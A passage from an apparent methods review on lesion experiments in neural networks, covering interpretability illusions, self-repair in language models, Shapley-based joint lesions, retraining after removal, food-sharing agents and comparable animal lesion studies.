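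The evidence that the other dimensions don't matter is weaker. The researchers randomised them only once, at the start of an episode, and the paper reports that these networks recover quickly from disturbances, so the key dimensions may have helped the network rebuild the rest within a few steps. The result shows that the key dimensions were enough to start the behaviour, but the others might still be needed while it continues. The experiment also covered only one maze task, one type of network and one training method.

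### A signal that acts through an idle route

Removing or inserting a signal can affect an agent's behaviour through a route the agent does not normally use, although experimenters usually assume otherwise. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that this can happen when the intervention changes a combination of units instead of each unit separately.

A small network from their paper copies its input, $x$, to its output through three internal units. For every input, $H_1 = x$, $H_2 = 0$ and $H_3 = x$. The output is

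$$\text{output} = 0 \cdot H_1 + 2 \cdot H_2 + 1 \cdot H_3$$

Only $H_3$ carries the input to the output. $H_1$ varies with the input, but the output does not depend on it. $H_2$ is an idle route because it could affect the output but is always zero.

Now suppose the experimenter suspects a direction that combines $H_1$ and $H_2$ equally. To change the signal along this direction, they add the same amount to both units until their average reaches the chosen value. The table shows the result when the input is 1 and the donor's input is 5.

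| Intervention | $H_1$, $H_2$, $H_3$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Replace $H_1$ with the donor's value | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Replace $H_2$ with the donor's value | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Replace $H_3$ with the donor's value | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| Set the average of $H_1$ and $H_2$ to zero | 0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0 |
| Set the average of $H_1$ and $H_2$ to the donor's value | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

Removing the signal along the combined direction makes the output vanish, and inserting the donor's signal makes the output follow the donor. The direction therefore appears necessary and sufficient, although neither $H_1$ nor $H_2$ contributes to the output in a normal run. The intervention uses the variation in $H_1$ to put a value into $H_2$, and $H_2$ then affects the output.

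Makelov and colleagues report the same effect in language models, both when the model must complete a sentence with the right name and when it must recall a fact. They think a search for directions that change the output is especially likely to find such routes, because it succeeds whether or not the model normally uses them. They don't reject the method altogether, though. In another part of the model, they found a direction that did seem to represent the position of a name, and they confirmed its role with further experiments. Distributed alignment search, one of the search methods they discuss, is still used and appears in *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for such methods.

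In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling these directions illusions. They regard the directions as real facts about how a network spreads information across units, and argue that Makelov and colleagues' test for an illusion can reject a correct explanation. The test splits a direction into a part that later components can read and a part they cannot. If changing only the readable part has a much smaller effect than changing the whole direction, the test counts the direction as an illusion.

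Wu and colleagues apply the test to $H_3$, the unit that carries the signal. Changing the whole direction gives an output of 5, but they calculate that changing only the readable part gives 1.8, so the test would wrongly reject $H_3$.

This result depends on whether the readable part is rescaled. That part is shorter than the original direction, and without rescaling, the calculation moves the signal only a fifth of the way to the donor's value. Rescaling it to full length gives an output of 5. (Wu and colleagues note that Makelov and colleagues' code does rescale, but they expect this to make $H_3$ look even more illusory.) The misleading combination of $H_1$ and $H_2$ gives 2.6 without rescaling and also 5 with it. In this small network, the test can't distinguish the real route from the idle one with or without rescaling.

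Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from language models. On the name task, changing the directions that Makelov and colleagues found in the disputed layers produced the predicted answer in at most 4.2% of cases, although GPT-2 performs the task with 91.6% accuracy. Wu and colleagues take this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues measured how much the intervention narrowed the gap between the two names' scores. The scores can shift without changing the model's answer, so the two measures don't necessarily conflict.

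Much of the disagreement is about what the experiment is for. An idle route is a discovery if researchers want to know which interventions can change a network's output, but a false positive if they want to know why the intact finder passes food, because the route was inactive when the finder made its normal decisions. In the small network, the experimenter can check for this by repeating both interventions on the combined direction while holding $H_2$ at its usual value of zero. The output then stays at 1 each time.

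## Can behaviour survive although the pathway normally produces it?

A finder that still passes food after a coupling-off lesion may never have used its partner's hunger signal, in which case the result is a true negative. But the result is a false negative if the pathway produced the passing before the lesion and something else produced it afterwards.

Two kinds of second route can hide a lesion's effect. A duplicate runs all the time alongside the pathway, while a backup starts only when the pathway fails. Suppose the finder's second route is the sight of its partner's empty bowl. The table shows how many of 50 hungry partners the finder feeds. For the last column, the experimenter cuts the pathway and holds the bowl route at the output it had in the same episode of the intact run, so that route can't respond to the lesion.

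| Wiring | Pathway cut | Bowl route cut | Both cut | Pathway cut, bowl route held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate: both routes always run | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Backup: the bowl route runs only when the pathway reads zero | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Unused pathway: only the bowl route leads to passing | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

Cutting the pathway alone can't distinguish the three wirings, because the result is the same for all of them. Cutting the bowl route alone identifies the wiring with the unused pathway, and holding the bowl route fixed identifies the one with the backup.

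Behaviour can also survive a lesion because the test is too easy to require the pathway. Suppose a finder with two pieces of food always passes one to its partner, and checks its partner's hunger only when it has a single piece. If the experimenter supplies plenty of food, the lesion will have no effect, although the pathway determines every choice when food is short. The test has to include episodes in which the finder can work out what to do only from its partner's signal.

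### Game-playing agents that never looked at the road

Norton (2026), in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reports true negatives in agents that learned Atari games from the screen. In most of them, the image-processing layers kept their random starting weights, and training changed only the later layers. Norton counted the active neurons (average output above 0.01) among the 64 in the first trained layer, set them to zero and measured the score again. In Pong, this left every agent with −21, the worst possible score, whether it had one active neuron or 64.

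The results were mixed in Freeway, where a chicken has to cross ten lanes of traffic. A car only knocks the chicken back, so an agent that presses UP on every frame gets about 65% of the best possible score without looking at the road. The table shows six agents with frozen image layers. SB3 and SF are training programs, and "sticky" means the game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action.

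| Agent | Active neurons, first layer | Intact score | First layer silenced | Second layer silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB3, seed 1 | 4 | 22.0 | 21.9 | 21.9 |
| SB3, seed 4 | 5 | 20.8 | 0.0 | 22.4 |
| SB3, sticky, seed 1 | 2 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SF, sticky, seed A | 0 | 21.1 | 21.5 | 21.4 |
| SF, sticky, seed B | 2 | 22.7 | 21.1 | 21.3 |
| SF, sticky, seed C | 1 | 22.2 | 21.5 | 20.8 |

Norton classes the neurons in four of the six agents as vestigial, meaning that removing any active ones causes no loss. Seed A has no active neurons, so Norton concludes that its whole policy lies in the bias terms, the fixed numbers that each layer adds whatever the input. These numbers favour UP, and the agent goes up whether or not it can see. The same explanation probably holds for the other three, because they score about as much as an agent that always chooses UP, both before and after the lesion.

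Silencing the first layer of seed A silenced nothing, which makes it an accidental sham. The score still moved by 0.4, so differences of this size need no explanation. Seed B lost 1.6, and its two neurons may have contributed a little. (Ruling that out would take an equivalence test.)

Norton classes the neurons of SB3 seed 4 as functional because the score fell to zero without them. The result in the last column makes this doubtful. With the second layer silenced, the agent scored 22.4, so the output biases alone were enough to play UP. When only the first layer was silenced, the second layer must have kept sending a constant signal that favoured some other action. The intact agent also did no better than constant UP, so its five neurons may have supplied only a steady level that the second layer needed, as in the earlier threshold agent, and no information about traffic. Norton replaced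 the neurons' outputs only with zeros. Replacing them with their averages would test this explanation.

Freeway agents can learn to use vision. When Norton trained the image layers too, all ten SF agents scored between 33.3 and 33.8. One SB3 agent scored 30 to 31, and its score fell to zero without its 62 active neurons. But two other SB3 agents with trained image layers had learned to press UP constantly, and their scores did not drop when Norton silenced their active neurons (12 in one agent and 16 in the other). Neither the game nor the number of active neurons is enough to tell whether a policy needs those neurons, so the experimenter has to run the lesion on each trained agent.

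### How researchers found self-repair

The best-documented false negatives come from language models. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2-small completes the sentences about Mary and John described earlier. Three attention heads, the "name movers", copy the right name to the output. When they removed these heads, other heads took over much of the copying. Researchers call this self-repair, meaning that other components change in a way that restores part of the lost output.

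In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the intact model scores the right name 2.57 above the wrong one, and removing the three name movers reduces this gap by only 11%, to 2.29. The same lesion raises the contribution of eight known backup heads from 0.57 to 1.68. If the backups are also held at their intact outputs, as in the last column of the finder table, the gap falls by a further 0.57. The simple lesion therefore reduces the gap by 0.28, although at least 0.85 of it depends on the name movers. The backups already contribute 0.57 in the intact model, so they are partly duplicates as well as backups.

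McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for the same thing in a larger model, Chinchilla 7B, as it completed factual statements. They measured each layer's importance by its direct contribution to the score of the model's preferred answer, and by how far that score fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output on 15 other prompts. Because a lesion also disturbs later layers, they expected the fall in score to be at least as large as the direct contribution. For most layers and prompts, it was smaller.

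In examples from McGrath and colleagues, removing one attention layer made a later one contribute more. When they removed layer 18, for instance, layer 20 compensated for part of the loss. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads, and noted that the compensation was only partial on average. The model had trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training, so self-repair doesn't require training with missing parts.

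These studies used narrow sets of prompts, and McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads while several models read ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. They defined self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{score} - \Delta\text{direct}$$

where Δscore is the change in the score of the correct next token and Δdirect is the change in the head's own contribution to it. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

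Many heads in the later layers of each model showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda conclude that researchers can still find the most important heads despite incomplete repair, because a few heads matter far more than the rest. Heads of borderline importance are easier to misclassify. They also observe informally that some basic heads, such as those that continue a repeated sequence, did not seem to be repaired at all.

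### What causes it

Part of the effect is arithmetic. Before a language model produces its scores, a normalising step divides its internal state by a number proportional to the size of that state. Removing a head usually shrinks the state, so the division enlarges everything that remains. If $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the lesion, the score changes by

$$\Delta\text{score} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct}$$

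If a head contributes 0.5 to a token's score of 15, and the lesion shrinks the divisor so that $S/S'$ is 1.02, the score changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% rescaling hides more than half of the head's contribution, although no other component has compensated for the lesion. Replacing the output of one head in Pythia-160M with values from other text shrank the divisor on 91% of the tokens where the head mattered most. Replacing it with zero shrank the divisor on all of them.

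Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the backup heads kept about 80% of their increase in importance when the divisors could not change. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to rescaling. The three studies measured different quantities, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but in the two recent ones, rescaling was not the main cause of compensation on the tasks tested.

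A second cause is that some components counteract others. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the right answer's score and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. *Copy Suppression* (2023) traced 39% of the self-repair in the name task to two heads that normally lower the score of the name the model is about to give. Other heads had no large negative effect in the intact model but began to contribute after the lesion.

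Ahmad and colleagues argue that opposition of this kind accounts for self-repair in general. In their graded-dose experiment on true-or-false statements, 68 later components responded reliably, and 52 of them moved against the altered signal. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B-it lowered the verdict's score by 2.1 in the intact model and raised it by 3.9 once the signal had been weakened and then reversed. On this account, the neuron always opposes the signal by a fixed proportion rather than detecting damage, so a lesion that weakens the signal also weakens the opposition.

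A small lesion effect means different things under opposition and backup. If a neuron always cancels 0.7 of a head's contribution of 1.0, the head's net effect on the output is 0.3, and the lesion measures it correctly. With a true backup, the lesion understates what the head was doing. The evidence for opposition as a general explanation is narrow, because it comes mainly from one true-or-false task and from components chosen for their links to words about truth. In GPT-2-small's name task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach fitted this explanation.

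Layers commonly oppose each other in undamaged models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven families of language model, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. In OLMo 7B the pattern was absent 5% of the way through training and had begun to appear by 21%, so the model learned it. But it can't be the whole cause of self-repair, because it was missing from GPT-2, where researchers first found self-repair.

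Rushing and Nanda suggest how a true backup could arise without any mechanism for detecting damage. Several heads may be able to do the same job, and the first to do it may also remove the signal that the job needs doing. If that head is gone, the signal remains and a later head responds. In support, they gave the backup heads the input that the name movers normally receive, and the backups began to copy names too. Training may add more backups. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that self-repair of one name mover increased as GPT-2-small trained further on the name task, but it only hypothesises that the number of backup heads had grown. (An agent can also recover by training after a lesion, which is a separate matter for the next section.)

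### Lesioning pathways in combination

Lesioning one component can't reveal whether another duplicates it or backs it up, so researchers also lesion several at once. In 2003, Ranit Aharonov and colleagues lesioned many combinations of neurons in the small neural networks of evolved agents and used the results to estimate each neuron's contribution. In 2004, Alon Keinan and colleagues based the estimate on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings fairly among its members.

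Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ pathways and $v(S)$ the agent's performance when only the pathways in $S$ are intact. The Shapley value of pathway $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The term in brackets is the improvement from adding pathway $i$ to the set $S$. The fraction weights each set so that the sum is the average improvement over all possible orders of adding the pathways.

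Two pathways, A and B, can be added in two orders, and A's Shapley value is the average of what it adds in each. If either pathway is enough for helping, A adds 1 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, so its value is ½. If helping needs both, A adds 0 when it comes first and 1 when it comes second, so its value is again ½. The same holds for B.

The two cases look completely different under single lesions. Let $D_A$, $D_B$ and $D_{AB}$ be the performance lost by cutting A, B or both. The interaction term is the loss from the joint lesion beyond the sum of the single losses:

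$$I_{AB} = D_{AB} - D_A - D_B$$

| How the pathways combine | Loss from cutting A | Loss from cutting B | Loss from cutting both | Interaction | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | ½ |
| Both are needed | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | ½ |
| Each supplies half | ½ | ½ | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Neither matters | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The joint lesion distinguishes two pathways that can replace each other from two that do nothing, which single lesions can't do. The interaction term distinguishes the three cases that share a Shapley value of ½. Reporting only the Shapley values would divide the credit fairly but lose the information about how the pathways work together. In the name task, removing the name movers and their backups together did 1.9 times the summed damage of the two separate lesions, so the interaction was positive and the two groups could partly replace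 each other.

These figures don't distinguish a duplicate from a backup, because the two wirings gave identical results under every ordinary lesion in the finder table. Telling them apart still requires holding the second route at its intact output or recording whether it was active before the damage.

### The cost of testing combinations

With $n$ components there are $2^n$ combinations to test, which is 1,024 for ten components and about a million for twenty. GPT-2-small has 144 attention heads, which gives about 2 × 10⁴³ combinations. Testing only pairs would reduce this to 10,296 joint lesions, but would miss cases where three or more heads can replace one another.

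Sampling makes the Shapley value practical to estimate. The experimenter draws a random order, removes the components one at a time in that order and records how much performance falls at each step. Each order gives one measurement per component. The average of a component's measurements over $m$ orders estimates its Shapley value with a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{m}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of those measurements.

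The number of orders needed can still be large. If 144 heads shared a behaviour equally, each would have a value of 1/144, or about 0.007. In a bad case, performance collapses all at once, so the whole loss is assigned to one head in each order. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of that value would then take 14,300 orders, or about two million combinations. A typical combination also has about half the heads missing, which makes the out-of-distribution problem worse.

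*Conditional Co-Ablation* avoids most of this computation by testing only which components become more important once a set the researcher has already identified is removed. It lesions each candidate twice, with the set present and with it removed, and ranks candidates by how much more effect the lesion has when the set is gone. This increase combines the interactions of every order between the candidate and the set, so the researcher doesn't have to measure them one by one. For the name task, the method takes 284 evaluations, each over the full set of prompts.

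The ranking placed a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage lowered the figure to 40%, so the method was not merely picking up heads that matter in any damaged network. The method also chose better than chance in eight other language models. Across several kinds of circuit, though, its rankings agreed only weakly with direct measurements of repair (average rank correlation 0.12). The method finds candidates for a joint lesion, but the experimenter still has to run that lesion.

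A hand-built agent with four named pathways has only 16 combinations of intact and lesioned pathways. An experimenter can test them all and publish every result, so there is no need to sample combinations or summarise each pathway with a single score.

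## Is removing a pathway after training the same as training without it?

Removing a pathway after training has a different effect from training without it because, self-repair aside, an agent can adapt to the loss only while its parameters are still being trained.

| When the experimenter removes the pathway | Question the result answers |
|---|---|
| After training, with all parameters frozen (test-time lesion) | What does this agent use? |
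| After training, followed by more training | What can this agent recover with the parts it has left? |
| Before training starts | Can an agent of this design learn the task without the pathway? |

Cutting a pathway after training, retraining the agent after the cut, and training a new agent without the pathway can all give different results. Suppose a trained finder follows the hunger reading and feeds 50 out of 50 hungry partners, although it could also see their bowls. With the pathway cut, it feeds none. The experimenter then trains it for another 10,000 choices. If a reading of zero makes it feed its partner only once in 1,000 choices, it will at first have almost no chance to discover that feeding a partner with an empty bowl is rewarded, and it may recover only enough to feed 20. A new agent without the pathway starts by feeding its partner in about half its choices, so it soon discovers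 this and learns to feed all 50.

The last two results can also be reversed. An agent may first try passing because of the hunger reading. An agent that never had the reading might then never learn to pass, while a trained finder that loses it needs only a little more training to use the bowl instead.

If an agent learns the task without the pathway, the task doesn't require it. Failure is weaker evidence that the task does require it, because a solution may exist that this training method didn't find. Lowe and colleagues recommend comparing agents trained with and without a communication channel. Equal rewards would show that the task can be done without the channel, but agents trained with it might still depend on it.

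### Food-sharing agents that learn

Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, removed the coupling before training. In the simplest of their three environments, one agent, the possessor, has food, and its partner can only wait. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and high energy drops to low with probability 0.1 per step. The possessor's EAT action makes its own energy high, and its PASS action makes the partner's energy high. An episode lasts up to 2,000 steps but ends early if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps.

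The possessor is a small recurrent network that learns by trial and error. Its reward is the fall in its coupled distress, D, from one step to the next:

$$r_{t+1} = \beta\,(D_t - D_{t+1})$$

Here β is a fixed scale. Yoshida and Man trained 20 agents in each of four conditions, which match Sanyal's: no information about the partner ("none"), the partner's energy as an input only ("cognitive empathy"), coupling only ("affective empathy"), and both ("full empathy"). λ was 0.5 in the last two conditions.

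Only the affective and full agents learned to keep both animals fed. Affective agents passed food often, whatever their partner's state, while full agents passed it more selectively. The evidence for selectivity is a count of passes made while the partner was low, which also depends on how often the partner was low. Partners were rarely low in the affective condition, so a rate would have been a better measure.

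We can predict most of this from the reward. Going from low to high energy reduces an agent's distress by ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. If a possessor with high energy passes instead of eating, it runs a 10% risk of dropping to low, an expected loss of 0.29. Looking one step ahead, the earlier formula λ* = c/b gives these switching points:

- If the partner is low, passing relieves it by 2.94, so λ* = 0.29/2.94 = 0.1.
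- If the partner is high, passing only saves it from a 10% risk of dropping, so λ* = 0.29/0.29 = 1.

At λ = 0.5, a possessor that can see its partner's energy should therefore feed the partner when that energy is low and not when it is high. A possessor that can't see it should pass whenever the chance that its partner is low exceeds about 11%. That chance reaches 19% after two steps without feeding, so this possessor should pass often. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, the 2025 version of the study, points out before reporting any training that eating is always best when λ is zero.

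The other two environments are harder to work out by hand. In the second, the possessor moves along five squares, fetching food at one end and delivering it at the other. In the third, both agents roam a two-dimensional field, and an agent whose energy falls below −0.7 can't move until the other feeds it. Random accidents also immobilise agents. An immobile agent loses 0.001 energy per step, and the episode ends when its energy reaches −1, so a rescuer has about 300 steps to bring food. Again, helping developed only in the affective and full conditions.

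The 2025 version also tested agents that had to infer their partner's energy. A fixed network turned each agent's energy into five visible numbers that served as a kind of facial expression. The possessor trained a decoder to recover its own energy from its own expression, then applied the decoder to its partner's expression. On the five-square track, episodes averaged about 350 steps in the cognitive condition, 2,147 in the affective one and over 2,600 in the full one. A partner that starts at its set level and never eats would last about 333 steps (1/0.003), so the cognitive agents gave their partners almost no help.

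Affective agents with an untrained decoder still averaged 1,628 steps, which Yoshida and Man did not expect. An untrained decoder is a fixed random function, so its output can still vary with the partner's energy. Feeding the partner would lower the decoded distress with some random functions but not others. The wide variation in the results fits this explanation. The published interval of ±795 over 20 runs implies a standard deviation of about 1,700 steps, which is larger than the average.

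### What lesions of the trained agents would add

These experiments compare groups of separately trained agents. Agents in different groups started from different random weights and learned from different experiences, and those in the cognitive and full conditions had an extra input. The comparison is good evidence that coupling during training causes helping to develop, but it doesn't identify what a trained agent uses when it decides to pass.

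The difference matters for Yoshida and Man's agents because their coupling is part of the reward, which the network no longer uses once training ends. Setting λ to zero after training should therefore have no effect on them. Sanyal's finder calculates a coupled score every time it chooses, so the same change affects its next choice.

The table gives predictions, because Yoshida and Man ran no lesions on finished agents. We assume that a full agent with high energy passes exactly when its partner-energy input is low.

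| Change to a finished agent | Affective | Full |
|---|---|---|
| Sham: write the partner-energy input back | Has no such input | No change |
| Set λ to zero, parameters frozen | No change | No change |
| Hold the partner-energy input at "high" | Has no such input | Passing stops |
| Supply the input from a random donor | Has no such input | Passing no longer follows the partner's state |
| Set λ to zero and continue training | Passing dies out | Passing dies out |

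An experimenter who only set λ to zero after training would conclude that coupling is irrelevant to helping. If training then continued, helping would disappear, and new agents trained without coupling would never develop it. To match Sanyal's lesion, a coupling-off lesion has to cut the input through which the trained network receives its partner's energy.

An affective agent has no such input, but it could still time its passes, because its recurrent memory can track how long ago it last fed its partner. Clearing that memory at every step would test this. If the agent still passed as often but at irregular intervals, it had been using the memory for timing.

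### When two objectives share a best policy

Training runs can also differ by chance when the removed part of an objective did not affect which policies were optimal. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) proves this for agents trained to satisfy written specifications. In one example, an agent crossing a frozen lake must reach a goal without falling into a hole. A further clause requires it to visit a reset square if it steps on an activation square. One eight-move route that visits both squares and another that avoids the activation square both satisfy the whole specification.

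Suppose the experimenter deletes the reset clause and trains new agents. Call the original specification *strong* and the shortened one *weak*. Any episode that satisfies the strong one also satisfies the weak one. The agent earns a fixed reward for satisfying its specification, so its expected reward is proportional to the probability that it does. If a policy π satisfies the strong specification every time, then

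$$P_\pi(\text{weak}) \ge P_\pi(\text{strong}) = 1$$

and π earns the maximum reward under both objectives. An agent could learn the same policy from either one. If two runs produce different policies, the learner may simply have settled on different members of a set of equally good policies.

The theorem requires a policy that satisfies the strong specification with certainty, and a reward that either depends only on satisfaction or is shaped in a particular way that leaves the best policies unchanged. Differences in behaviour can still be meaningful when the theorem applies. If 50 agents trained with a clause behave differently from 50 trained without it, by more than chance would explain, then changing the objective affected which policies this learner tends to find. But that wouldn't show that the shorter objective favours the new behaviour, and finding no difference wouldn't show that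 the clause had no influence on the original agents.

Bacchiani also ran a positive control with two objectives that no single policy can satisfy, one requiring a visit to the activation square and the other forbidding it. All 50 agents in each group learned their own objective, and the squares the two groups visited differed far more than chance would produce. Flawed tests may be common in practice. In 173 published specifications, Bacchiani found 4,526 places where an experimenter might weaken a clause, and only 631 passed a basic check that the change made a usable test. Bacchiani trained no agents on those specifications, so these figures don't show how often a flawed test leads to a wrong conclusion.

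The same reasoning applies to the food-sharing results. In the simplest environment, passing food always leaves an uncoupled possessor worse off, so ties can't explain why it never learned to help. On the five-square track, a meal lasts the possessor about 33 steps, while fetching food, delivering it and walking back takes 10. An uncoupled possessor could feed its partner between its own meals and lose almost nothing, so a policy that keeps both well fed is close to optimal with or without coupling. In the 20 cognitive runs, seeing a partner's need didn't lead this learner to help, but the runs don't show that helping conflicted with its reward.

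### The same behaviour from a different mechanism

Agents trained without a pathway may behave like intact ones but work differently inside. In *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning*, Wispinski, Stone and colleagues (2026) trained agents on a standard test from monkey research. Some dots on a screen drift left or right while others move randomly, and the agent answers "left" or "right" or waits for more evidence.

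Many units in the agents' recurrent memory built up activity gradually before a response, and did so faster when the motion was clearer. Neurons in a monkey's parietal cortex do the same, which researchers take as a sign that the animal accumulates evidence until it has enough.

Wispinski and colleagues then trained nine agents with an ordinary layer in place of the recurrent one. These agents learned faster, and their choices and response times varied with task difficulty in a similar way. But the example unit from this layer changed only on the last step before a response. The agents seem to have waited for a single sample strong enough to act on, a strategy called extrema detection.

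A calculation shows how this can work as well as accumulation. Suppose each sample of motion is a random number with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, where a positive number favours the right answer. An agent that answers from its first sample is right 69% of the time. If it instead waits for a sample above 2 or below −2, it is right with probability

$$\frac{P(x>2)}{P(x>2)+P(x<-2)} = \frac{0.067}{0.067+0.006} \approx 91\%$$

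and waits about 14 samples on average. An agent that averages its samples reaches the same accuracy with about eight. Both outperform an agent that always uses the first sample, so high accuracy doesn't show that an agent accumulates evidence.

The original agents may well have needed recurrence, since their memory units appeared to hold the accumulated evidence, but an experimenter who looked only at behaviour after training without it might conclude otherwise. Clearing that memory in a trained agent would directly test whether the agent needs it. Xie's result was similar: a language model that never saw rewards in training still predicted choices well. The evidence for extrema detection is only suggestive, because it comes mainly from activity in representative agents.

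### Retraining only the output

Voce, Giannakakis and Clopath (2026), in *Cortico-cerebellar modularity as an architectural inductive bias for efficient temporal learning*, used all three timings on one design. They attached a module inspired by the cerebellum, a brain region involved in coordination and learning, to a recurrent core of 64 units. At every step the module received the core's state and the current input, and its output was added to the core's next update.

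The networks received strings of zeros and ones. In the matching task, they had to output whether the last digit matched the one N − 1 steps earlier. In the parity task, they had to output whether the last N digits contained an odd number of ones. Training started at N = 2 and moved to the next N each time accuracy passed 98%.

| Removal of the module | Matching task | Parity task |
|---|---|---|
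| After training | Accuracy falls by 37 points | Accuracy falls by 45 points, close to chance |
| After training, then output layer retrained | Partial recovery at larger N | Little recovery |
| Before training, with a larger core | Reaches N = 31.0 (34.7 with the module) | Reaches N = 16.3 (19.0 with the module) |

Removing the module at test time severely impaired performance, but networks trained without it reached nearly as high an N. They took about twice as long to reach half the highest N, needing 443 rounds of training instead of 217 on the matching task and 300 instead of 146 on parity. The module therefore sped up learning but was not necessary for it, and networks trained with the module came to depend on it. Each figure is an average of only three training runs.

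After the lesion, the core might still have held the answer in a form that the old output layer couldn't read. Voce and colleagues retrained the output layer to rule this out. If this explained the lesion's effect, retraining should have restored performance. Their main text reports that accuracy did not recover, but the fuller results in the appendix show partial recovery on the matching task.

This control doesn't show whether the core could have relearned the tasks, because its weights stayed frozen. It also doesn't show whether the core needed the module's changing signal or only its usual level, because the lesion set the signal to zero and a new output layer can't undo how that affected the core. Retraining the core would answer the first question, and a separate test that replaces the signal with its average would answer the second.

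Voce and colleagues gave the networks trained without the module a larger core, to keep the number of parameters about equal. By their formula, a network with one output head would need around 200 recurrent units instead of 64. This is a fair test of whether the module is a good use of parameters, but a 64-unit core trained without the module might have done much worse. The type of core also matters. With gated units, which control what they store and forget, networks without the module did slightly better on the matching task than networks with it (33.7 against 32.3).

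### Sudden and permanent lesions in animals

Neuroscientists have a related problem, because silencing a brain region for an hour can do more harm than destroying it. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. In their earlier work, rats with permanent lesions of the motor cortex could still do this when tested five to ten days later. But when Otchy and colleagues silenced a much smaller part of the motor cortex with a drug, the rats' performance collapsed. They later destroyed the motor cortex in one of these rats, and ten days later the rat performed as well as before.

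They found the reason in zebra finches, where a region called Nif sends excitatory signals to HVC, the region that generates the timing of the song. Five birds with Nif destroyed sang normally when they resumed singing two days later. Five others, with Nif silenced by the drug, sang within about 20 minutes, but their songs resembled the babbling of young birds. Injecting the same dose just above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect, so the babbling was not caused by the drug leaking into HVC.

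Otchy and colleagues then recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on one side of the brain. Activity in HVC dropped at once and recovered over the following hours. The song was partly degraded at first but normal by the second day. In a simulation, HVC neurons that lost their input from Nif often failed to fire, and the song broke off early. Letting the neurons adjust their own sensitivity restored the song. Nif therefore seems to have supplied a level of excitation that HVC needed to run, while HVC held the song itself.

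A frozen network can't make this adjustment, so a test-time lesion resembles sudden silencing however long it lasts. The experimenter can make the adjustment instead. Suppose a later unit receives $az + b$, where $z$ is the pathway's signal with average $\mu$. Zeroing $z$ leaves only $b$. Adding $a\mu$ to restore the unit's average input gives $a\mu + b$, which is also what the unit receives when the experimenter replaces $z$ with its average. For a simple connection like this one, a mean lesion therefore shows how the agent would behave after such a recovery, without any retraining on the task.

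Recovery after a permanent lesion can also be a false negative, because another region may have compensated for the loss (*Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*). In monkeys, for example, destroying either the frontal eye field or the superior colliculus impairs voluntary eye movements only temporarily, but destroying both impairs them permanently (*Methods matter*).

Even full recovery of a behaviour doesn't mean that the original mechanism has returned. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers permanently muted many of the inhibitory neurons in songbirds' HVC. The birds' songs were badly disrupted for 30 to 90 days and then became highly similar to the originals, but some HVC activity remained abnormal.
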